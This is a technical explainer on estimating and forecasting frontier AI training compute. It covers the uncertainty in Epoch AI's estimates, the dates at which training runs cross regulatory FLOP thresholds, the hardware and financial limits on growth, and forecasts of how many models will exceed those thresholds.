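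Both probabilities are probably somewhat high. The 2.2 is an arithmetic average of the seven factors. Averaging on the logarithmic scale gives about 2.0, which lowers the chances to 34% and 21%. The lower average also fits better with Epoch AI's interval, which ends at a factor of 5.0. With an average of 2.0, one error in twenty would exceed a factor of about 5.5, compared with about seven for an average of 2.2. An upward bias, if real, would lower the chances further. Still, a forecaster who treats a model estimated at 7 × 10^24 as below the threshold has roughly a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

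The same calculation works for the confidence grades in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI defines each grade as a 90% interval, which extends a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Dividing the logarithm of each factor by 1.645 gives the standard deviation of log compute.

| Size of error | Standard deviation (OOM) | Chance above 10^25 at an estimate of 5 × 10^24 | At 7 × 10^24 | At 2 × 10^25 |
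|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 15% | 30% | 85% |
| Benchmark test (average 2.2) | 0.43 | 24% | 36% | 76% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 31% | 40% | 69% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 37% | 43% | 63% |

A model whose compute estimate is graded speculative and is twice the threshold is only modestly more likely than not to have crossed it. But the grades may overstate the error in compute, because each grade also covers the model's parameters and data and reflects the least certain of the three.

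### Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25

Epoch AI has used all three methods to list the models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It reviewed recent releases from companies with enough chips to train such a model, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and ByteDance. To find models from lesser-known developers, it searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to be above the threshold. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10^25 FLOP. It included OpenAI's Sora because people preferred Sora's output and OpenAI had enough chips.

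The list has 33 models and runs to about mid-2025. It labels nine estimates "high-precision", fourteen "low-precision" and ten "speculative", and eight of the speculative entries have no number. The argument for o1 and o3 is that OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

Several of the listed models could easily be below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, including Inflection-2.5. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, below the threshold. The researchers raised the estimate to 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2, which had a reported 1.0 × 10^25. The GPT-4 figure is itself based on second-hand accounts of the training run.

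Epoch AI believed another 22 models were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule them out. For some, the range of the estimate included the threshold. Others had too few details for any estimate, but their rankings and their developers' resources made a large training run possible. If each had a 24% to 36% chance of exceeding the threshold, as in the calculation above, five to eight of the 22 would be above it. The count of 33 is therefore better treated as the middle of a range that extends several models in both directions.

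Searching by scores finds models that perform well, so it could miss a large run by an obscure developer if the results were disappointing. It could also miss any model that its developer never announced.

### Why the data have become worse

Compute figures have long been missing for many models. When Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP in April 2024, they had another 86 that might have qualified but lacked confirmed training details. Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable new base models released in 2023. The gaps are concentrated among closed models, which include most of the largest ones.

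Reinforcement learning has since made compute harder to estimate, even for models with some published details. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Leaving out post-training then caused an error of 1%, or 0.004 OOM. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning productively. Epoch AI cites one estimate that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and an estimate that left it out would then be too low by a factor of two, or 0.3 OOM.

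Outsiders have little information for estimating the compute used in reinforcement learning. The formula based on parameters and tokens covers the data in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning the model also writes long attempts at each task, and developers seldom publish how many. Hardware-based estimates are also less reliable, because chips run less efficiently while a model is writing. In a study of AI companies' spending, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. Assuming 30% utilisation for chips that ran at 10% makes the estimate three times too high.

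Estimates of the training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, fall on both sides of the American threshold, depending on the evidence used. The list of 33 models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold, based on benchmark scores. A later Epoch AI table gives 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, but Epoch AI also argues that GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5. It uses around $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

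Reporting lag adds to the uncertainty about recent months. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release and finds others later, in periodic reviews of the literature. Any download will therefore include fewer models from the latest months than were released. Estimates also change or disappear. The list gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, while the later table has no compute figure for it.

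### What is public about the models of 2026

There is very little public information about the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026. The same table from Epoch AI, which includes models released up to May 2026, has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It lists 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable parameters. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September. Informal estimates online go up to about 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest closed models of the year, but these are guesses, including about which models are the largest.

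The table has figures for some closed models from the second half of 2025: Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26, GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. All three figures are graded speculative. If that grade is taken at face value, there is about a 42% chance that GPT-5's compute is above 10^26 and about a 22% chance that Grok 4's is below it.

Regulatory filings could close part of this gap, but it is unclear whether any filing in the EU or a US state has yet made a compute figure public. Epoch AI says it based its 33 entries on technical details, costs, benchmark scores and remarks by developers. The list also predates most of the filing requirements.

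Researchers can still estimate how many chips a developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, covering research, training and inference together. This total limits the size of any single training run. A developer with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation, and less if it also has to serve customers. That could rule out a run of 10^27 operations at a smaller company. With a million such chips, the limit is 3.4 × 10^27, and a flagship model could have used anywhere from below 10^26 to above 10^27 operations.

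## Fitting the growth trend and calculating a crossing date

To estimate a crossing date, a forecaster first fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date. The line's slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year.

### Fitting the line

Five models are enough to show how the fit works. Each had one of the largest known training runs when it came out. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

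| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | As a power of ten | Fitted line | Difference (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 23.48 | 23.48 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 25.30 | 25.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 25.70 | 25.76 | −0.06 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 26.66 | 26.53 | +0.13 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 26.70 | 26.79 | −0.09 |

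Least squares, the usual method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared differences. If x is the release date in years, y is the power of ten, and a bar marks an average, then

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 10.67 / 16.46 = 0.65 OOM a year

This is growth of about 4.4x a year, and the points scatter around the line by about 0.1 OOM.

GPT-3 came out almost three years before the next model in the table. Without it the slope is still 0.65, but its uncertainty more than doubles, because the other four models cover little more than two years. Short windows also increase the uncertainty in real datasets. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to notable models from 2010 to May 2024, it found growth of 4.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.7x to 4.6x. For the models after February 2022, it found 4.4x, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x.

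These intervals come from bootstrapping. Epoch AI draws models at random from its dataset, allowing repeats, until it has a new dataset of the same size. It refits the line, repeats the procedure many times and reports the range containing the middle 90% of the slopes. The interval shows how much the slope depends on which models happen to be in the sample. It doesn't account for future changes in the growth rate.

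### How the sample and the window change the slope

The same database can give growth rates from 3.3x to 9.5x a year. These are some of the results from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, all for periods ending in May 2024:

| Sample | Start | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Ten largest, without the AlphaGo models | 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
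| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo models | 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x–4.1x |
| All notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |

A notable model is one with a leading benchmark result, more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or wide use. Many notable models are small, so their trend describes AI research in general better than it describes the largest training runs.

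The 9.5x growth rate for language models mostly reflects catching up. In 2017 they were much smaller than the largest models of other kinds, and developers scaled them quickly once they proved useful. They reached the overall frontier around 2020, and growth among the largest language models then fell to about 5x. Extending the 9.5x trend would therefore have overestimated later growth.

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two Go programs from 2017, strongly affect the fitted trend because they used far more compute than other models of the time. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Even without them, Epoch AI found that frontier growth slowed around 2018. Its tentative explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale quickly until they needed dedicated clusters.

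The estimated growth rate also depends on how "frontier" is defined. Counting the ten largest models gives 5.3x a year, while an earlier Epoch AI definition, based on how far a model was above the recent average, gives 3.7x on the same data. Changing the number of largest models from five to twenty has little effect, since every estimate falls between 5.15x and 5.44x.

The largest language models since 2020 are the most suitable sample for forecasting when the first general-purpose model will cross a threshold. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for this group has grown 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

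Extrapolating an old growth rate can overestimate later compute. In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025), which is 11.5x a year. If growth had continued at this rate from GPT-3, the largest run would have reached 8 × 10^28 FLOP by July 2025, about 160 times the estimate for Grok 4.

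Epoch AI also checked its 4–5x range by starting from GPT-3 and predicting later models. At 4x a year, the largest model in March 2023 would have used about 10^25 FLOP, and at 5x about 3 × 10^25. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10^25. This was a fairly easy test, because the fit behind the 4–5x range already included GPT-4. Data from before GPT-3 gave growth rates of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. A forecaster using those rates in 2020 would have predicted a March 2023 record between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes GPT-4, but its top is almost nine times its bottom.

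### Calculating the date

The formula is

years to crossing = (log10 of threshold − log10 of current level) / OOM of growth a year

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 26.70 on the log scale. That is 0.30 OOM below 10^27, a gap that growth of 5x a year would close in 0.43 years, or a little over five months from July 2025. The gap to 10^28 is 1.30 OOM, which would take 1.86 years to close at the same rate.

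| Growth a year | OOM a year | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 0.78 | November 2025 | March 2027 |
| 5x | 0.70 | December 2025 | May 2027 |
| 4x | 0.60 | January 2026 | September 2027 |
| 2.5x | 0.40 | April 2026 | October 2028 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing. It is a rough guide to what happens if training compute can't grow faster than the chip supply.

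A forecaster has to count growth from the release date of the model used as the starting point. Suppose a forecaster in October 2026 takes Grok 4 as the largest known run but counts forward from October. The predicted crossing date for 10^28 is then August 2028 instead of May 2027, because the forecaster has assumed no growth in the fifteen months since Grok 4's release.

The crossing date also changes if the forecast starts from the fitted line instead of from Grok 4. In the five-model example, the line is at 6.1 × 10^26 in July 2025, slightly above Grok 4. At the fit's own slope, the line reaches 10^28 in May 2027, while a forecast from Grok 4 reaches it in July. When the sample is the five largest models, the line runs through the middle of the group, below the record-holder, so starting from the line usually gives a later date, and by a wider gap. If that line were at 2 × 10^26 in July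 2025 (an invented figure), it would reach 10^28 in December 2027 at 5x a year, seven months after a forecast from Grok 4 at the same rate.

Both dates can be right because they refer to different events. The line through the top five models shows when a typical leading model crosses the threshold. A forecast of the first crossing should add the usual gap between the record-holder and that line. Starting from the record-holder is simpler but biases the forecast toward an early date, because the model with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be overestimated.

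### Whether a model has already passed 10^27

At any growth rate in the table, some model should have passed 10^27 FLOP by spring 2026. But in September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Growth may have slowed sharply, but a lack of data is at least as plausible an explanation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a note that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

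OpenAI and Anthropic had enough hardware by the end of 2025 for a training run of 10^27 operations. About 290,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform that many operations in 100 days, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the time and Anthropic 1.2 million.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, considers model size instead. The page suggests that about 120 tokens per active parameter may be the most efficient ratio for a model that uses a moderately small share of its parameters for each token. A run of 10^27 FLOP would then need 1.2 trillion active parameters:

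6 × (1.2 × 10^12) × (120 × 1.2 × 10^12) = 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP

It argues that Anthropic's Mythos is plausibly one of the first models large enough to cross the threshold. This makes a crossing in 2026 believable but doesn't show that it happened.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether a model will reach 10^27 before June 2027, and the answer depends on what becomes public. The question resolves on a developer's statement, but if a model comes out with no compute information, the organisers wait for an Epoch AI estimate. A forecaster therefore needs the probability that a model reaches 10^27 and the probability that, if one does, somebody publishes a figure. If these are 90% and 60%, the probability of a "yes" is 54%.

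### How uncertain the date is

The level, the slope and the scatter each add uncertainty. If the three errors are independent and roughly normal, then

standard error of the date ≈ √(level² + (years × slope)² + scatter²) / OOM of growth a year

Each term under the root is a standard deviation. For the level, we assume 0.3 OOM, a factor of two, for Grok 4's compute. For the slope, Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x gives about 0.053 OOM a year. For the scatter, 0.2 OOM is a reasonable assumption. This is twice the scatter in the five-model fit, which understates the real scatter because the models were hand-picked.

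| Source of uncertainty | 90% range for 10^28 | 90% range for 10^29 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | ±8.5 months | ±8.5 months |
| Slope | ±2.8 months | ±5.0 months |
| Scatter | ±5.6 months | ±5.6 months |
| All three | ±10.6 months | ±11.3 months |

An error in the trend's level shifts every crossing date by the same amount, while an error in its slope shifts the dates for higher thresholds more. For 10^28, a better estimate of Grok 4's compute would narrow the forecast more than a better estimate of the growth rate. If Epoch AI's "speculative" grade for Grok 4 is taken at face value, uncertainty in the level alone makes the crossing date uncertain by more than two years in each direction.

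The combined range for 10^28 runs from June 2026 to April 2028. The early end is very unlikely, since OpenAI's whole end-2025 fleet would have needed five and a half months to perform 10^28 operations. Simulation handles this hardware limit better than the formula. The forecaster draws a level, a slope and a scatter at random, calculates the date, discards draws that need more chips than existed, and repeats this thousands of times. Simulation also captures a small asymmetry, in that growth of 4x instead of 5x delays 10^28 by 3.6 months, while growth of 6x brings it forward by only 2.3 months.

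The late end of the range is a bigger problem, because growth at 2.5x a year would put the crossing in October 2028, six months after the range ends. The slope interval describes average growth since 2020, so a forecaster has to judge separately whether the causes of that growth can continue.

### What produced the growth

Growth in training compute can be split into growth in spending and growth in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2x a year, close to the 5x trend, and spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth on a log scale. Spending grew more slowly over a longer period. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found growth of 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0x to 3.1x.

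Epoch AI also splits the growth into three factors, estimating that from 2018 the number of chips in a frontier run grew 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x and the length of the run 1.53x. The product is about 3.6x, below the 4.2x Epoch measured directly, because each factor is missing data for different models. Utilisation may have contributed another factor of 1.1, but only 22 models have figures for it.

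The two splits describe the same growth. More chips and longer runs both increase spending, so multiplying spending growth by growth in run length would count part of the growth twice.

#### Run length

A run can't usefully get longer forever, because a developer that starts early commits to older chips and methods. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date. A run of T years must start T years before then. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips become 1.35x better per dollar, the run starts with a combined disadvantage of 4.05^T. Its effective compute is then proportional to

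T × 4.05^(−T)

This is highest at T = 1 / ln(4.05) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate (90% interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months). Run length has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit is soft, since a run of either six or twelve months still gets about 94% of the maximum effective compute in this model. Legal thresholds are set in physical compute, which keeps rising for as long as the run continues, so a developer could still pass one with an inefficiently long run.

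If training runs stop getting longer, removing that 1.4x yearly contribution would cut growth in training compute from 5x to 3.6x a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* implies a larger slowdown, because it finds that the computing power used for frontier runs has grown only about 2.4x a year. A slowdown beginning in May 2027 would hardly change the 10^28 crossing date, but it would delay the 10^29 crossing from October 2028 to March 2029 at 3.6x a year, or to January 2030 at 2.4x.

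#### Chips and power

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year, and the record for data centre power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3x a year. More efficient hardware explains the difference. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the efficiency gain at roughly 40% a year, and 2.3 × 1.4 is about 3.2.

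Single sites are therefore growing more slowly than training runs have grown. Runs can keep growing faster than sites for a while by lasting longer, using a larger share of a site or spreading across several sites.

The sites already operating or under construction provide a check on the 10^28 date. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known site, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation, the whole site would need about six and a half months for 10^28 operations, so a run ending in mid-May 2027 would have to start around the beginning of November 2026. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that time, but SpaceXAI has agreed to rent part of the site to Anthropic.

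In a post reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expected no site with meaningfully more capacity until the second half of 2027, and a return to trend soon after. Meta's Hyperion, for example, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for 10^28 operations in under three months. May 2027 is therefore possible, but late 2027 or early 2028 looks more plausible. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so forecasters can check planned capacity about that far ahead.

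#### Finance

Epoch AI's rough estimate is that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. A run twenty times as large would cost around $5 billion in mid-2027, allowing for cheaper computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend ten times that amount, $50 billion, on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at Anthropic's building plans and also concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

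Money could become a constraint later. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projects that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need other sources of money to keep building at the same pace.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far been able to grow faster than the chip supply because they started with a small share of it, probably 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI example, two leading developers together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. Sustaining 4x annual growth would require worldwide AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1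 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

#### Experiments, inference and pauses

Final training runs use a small part of what developers spend on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put their share of research and development compute at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and, among Chinese companies, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's total compute in 2025 went to inference, so final runs may have used only around 5% of the total.

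OpenAI's end-2025 fleet could perform about 2.2 × 10^28 operations in a year at 40% utilisation. If final training runs used about 5% of this, they would total 1.1 × 10^27 operations. A single run of 10^28 would take 46% of the fleet's year, or 11% if the fleet quadrupled again. Moving all research and development compute into final runs would raise their share from about 5% to about half, a tenfold increase equal to about 1.4 years of growth at 5x a year. But developers would lose the experiments they need to find out which methods deserve a large run. Taking chips from inference as well would reduce their revenue.

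The training pauses of 2026 are a different kind of limit, since they stop training while the supply of chips continues to grow. If a developer resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, a three-month pause delays all its later crossings by three months, which is 0.17 OOM of growth at 5x a year. If it instead uses the chips that arrived during the pause to start a larger run, it can make up some or all of the delay. A pause by one developer may not affect the industry's first crossing. If a rival is 0.2 OOM behind and growing equally fast, the leader's pause can delay the first crossing by at most three and a half months, however long the pause lasts.

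### GPT-5 and the models that followed

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not follow the growth trend of its predecessors. If OpenAI's training compute had grown 5x a year from GPT-4, it would have reached almost 10^27 FLOP by then. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about one-fourteenth of that and less than GPT-4.5 very likely used.

Epoch AI attributes the drop mainly to reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length. It roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would perform about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the newer post-training.

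OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Larger models need more compute for each attempt at a task, the methods still needed testing, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP training run would have needed at least 200,000 of them.

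OpenAI's total use of compute grew while the part that counts toward a legal threshold shrank. Its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The industry record did not fall, since xAI had released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5. The reversal is a large departure from the trend in a forecast about OpenAI, but it doesn't affect a forecast of the first model to cross a threshold.

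According to Epoch AI, most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of less than 1.6x a year, compared with 5x a year for the largest runs. The largest model was often not the best one, so a forecaster who uses the 5x trend to predict when the best model will cross a threshold will probably pick too early a date.

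In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the slowdown would be temporary. It argued that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further gains would then again require more compute overall. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but said that shortages of good data or suitable reinforcement learning tasks could prevent that. You's forecast was that the next 10^27 FLOP pre-training run would not come until 2027.

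Public data can't settle this yet. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 without a published compute figure. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong page, gives an unofficial estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly also OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 used that much, OpenAI increased its training compute about twentyfold after GPT-5 and made up most of the gap.

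For the industry, 1.3 × 10^27 in mid-2026 would mean growth of only 2.6x in the year after Grok 4. The same page expects 2 × 10^28 in 2028, or growth of 3.9x a year from 2026. At that rate from mid-2026, training compute would reach 10^28 around the end of 2027. This is about seven months later than the forecast of 5x a year from Grok 4, and closer to what the data centres under construction would allow.

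## Forecasting how many models will be above a threshold

A regulator's work begins when the first model crosses the threshold. The amount of work depends on how many models follow, because the regulator may have to read a notification, check test results and track incidents for each one. A regulator that expects too few models will hire too few people, and lawmakers who make the same mistake may burden far more companies than they intended.

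A forecast can use several counts. The number of new models per year determines how many notifications arrive. The cumulative total is closer to the number of models with continuing duties, though it includes some that developers have since withdrawn. The number of developers is smaller than either count. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries from 12 developers, and 19 of those entries are from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

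Two detailed forecasts of model counts came out in spring 2025, one in April and one from Epoch AI at the end of May. In both, the number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster and faster for several years.

### Why the count accelerates

As an invented example, suppose the industry releases 40 models every year. Each year, five are within one OOM of that year's largest run, eight are one to two OOM below it, twelve are two to three OOM below, and the other fifteen are smaller still. The largest run is exactly 10^26 FLOP in year 0 and grows by 0.7 OOM a year.

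In year 2 the largest run is 1.4 OOM above 10^26. All five models in the top group are therefore over the threshold. If the models in each group are evenly spread on the log scale, so are 0.4 of the eight in the next group:

5 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.2 new models

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 | Cumulative total | Cumulative total if releases grow 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
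| 1 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 8.2 | 11.7 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 14.2 | 25.9 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10^28 | 22.6 | 48.5 | 82.7 |

The number of new models above the threshold rises every year even when the total number of releases doesn't grow. Small models are more common than large ones, so as the frontier moves up, the threshold sits lower in the distribution, where there are more models. The last column includes growth in the number of releases, which raises the count further.

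The acceleration can't last forever, because once nearly every new model is above the threshold, the yearly number can grow only as fast as total releases. The cumulative count in Epoch AI's forecast grows more slowly than an exponential.

If the threshold is instead defined relative to the largest run, the example has five new models within one OOM of the frontier every year. If releases grow by 18% a year, that number does too.

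The number of models above the 10^23 threshold has already grown this way for several years. Rahman and colleagues counted 11 in 2020 and 81 in 2024. By May 2025, Epoch AI put the number at 324 or more. The 2024 count left out 86 models for lack of training details, but even if all of them had qualified, the total would have roughly doubled in about a year.

### The April forecast: from total compute to models

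The April forecast starts from all the computation used for AI and works down to individual models in four steps:

1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1x a year.
2. Training gets 40% of it at first and 30% later.
3. The training compute is divided among models of different sizes.
4. The largest run gets a certain share, which sets the top of the size range.

The drop in training's share from 40% to 30% lowers training compute by only 0.12 OOM, which growth of 4.1x a year makes up in about two and a half months.

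The last two steps turn operations into a number of models. As an invented example, suppose developers have 10^28 operations for training in one year. The largest run takes 20%, or 2 × 10^27. Another 70% goes to models within one OOM of it, which average 5 × 10^26 each, and the remaining 10% to models one to two OOM below it, which average 5 × 10^25:

- (0.7 × 10^28) / (5 × 10^26) = 14 models
- (0.1 × 10^28) / (5 × 10^25) = 20 models

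Fifteen models, including the largest, are within one order of magnitude of the frontier. The 20 models below that range together use half as much compute as the largest run. Counts are therefore hard to predict from a compute budget, because a small change in how developers divide the budget can add or remove many models.

The forecast for the end of 2028 is:

| Threshold | Median number of models | 90% interval |
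|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Both intervals span a factor of about three. For a frontier-connected threshold one OOM below the largest run, the forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change over time. The invented example shows why this kind of method gives a steady number. If total training compute grows 4.1x and the shares stay the same, every model uses 4.1 times as much compute, and there are still 15 within one OOM of the frontier. This result depends on the shares staying the same, which is a separate assumption from the growth rate.

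### Epoch AI's six inputs

Epoch AI starts with the largest training run and uses three inputs to estimate it: the cost of the computing cluster, the operations per second that each dollar buys, and the length of the run. In early 2025 the largest cluster cost about $3 billion. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of Epoch AI's range with servers and networking included, that bought about 83,000 chips. At an assumed 40% utilisation, a 100-day run would perform

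83,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) = 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is close to the lower estimates for Grok-3.

The other three inputs are the number of notable models released each year, the number with more than 10% of the largest run's compute, and how model sizes since 2010 have been distributed relative to the largest run. Epoch AI adjusts this distribution to match the chosen number of models above the 10% mark. It then draws each year's models from the distribution at random and counts how many exceed each threshold.

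Three of the six inputs vary between scenarios. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters they are already building, but disappointing progress stops them from going much further. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many companies keep up with the frontier. The median scenario assumes that past trends continue.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
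|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within one OOM of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

The median path has about 10 models above 10^26 at the start of 2026 and 80 at the start of 2028. Epoch AI gives 80% intervals around each path, but these cover only uncertainty in the three inputs that are the same in every scenario. They leave out uncertainty about investment and the number of models, so they are too narrow to use as prediction intervals. Random variation in the draws is fairly small. If models crossed the threshold independently, an expected count of 30 would have a 90% range of about 21 to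 39, while the scenarios range from 10 to 80.

Frontier training compute grows more slowly in Epoch AI's median scenario than Epoch AI's description suggests. Epoch AI describes the scenario as continuing growth in training compute of 4.6x a year, with investment growing about 3x a year. But investment needs to grow only about 2.3x a year to go from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. Combined with Epoch AI's median growth in price performance (1.3x a year) and run length (about 1.13x a year), that gives 3.4x a year for training compute.

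The evidence for growth in the number of models is weaker than the evidence for growth in compute. The median scenario assumes growth of 18% a year, the average since 2010 for notable models with compute estimates. Linear growth of three or four models a year fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better, and the conservative scenario uses it. When Epoch AI extended the data back to 2000, exponential growth fit better. The number has also fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks this is mostly a reporting lag, since a paper can take years to collect the 1,000 citations that would make its model notable.

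In 2025, when 10^26 FLOP was near the frontier, the number of models above it depended mostly on how many companies kept up with the leader. Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP to be an average size by 2030, so the total number of models will matter much more. The shape of the size distribution matters throughout, and using the distribution from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by up to a factor of two.

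### Where the two forecasts differ

Epoch AI's median scenario has about 80 models above 10^26 at the start of 2028, and the April forecast has 81 at the end of that year, so Epoch AI is roughly a year ahead. If the count in Epoch AI's median scenario grows at a constant rate between 2028 and 2030, it will be about 140 by the end of 2028, which is inside the April forecast's 90% interval of 45 to 148. The same calculation gives about 33 for the conservative scenario and 280 for the aggressive one, both outside the interval. Epoch AI doesn't give its scenarios probabilities, but anyone who considers both the conservative and aggressive scenarios realistic would need a wider interval than the April forecast's.

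The forecasts also differ on which models will be above the threshold. Epoch AI's forecast of 11 models near the frontier in 2030 is based on growth of 11% a year, which implies about seven in 2026, half the April figure. From 2025 to 2028 they add up to about 31, compared with about 60 in the April forecast. So in Epoch AI's median scenario, less than a quarter of the models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 would have been near the frontier when they came out, compared with possibly as many as three-quarters in the April forecast.

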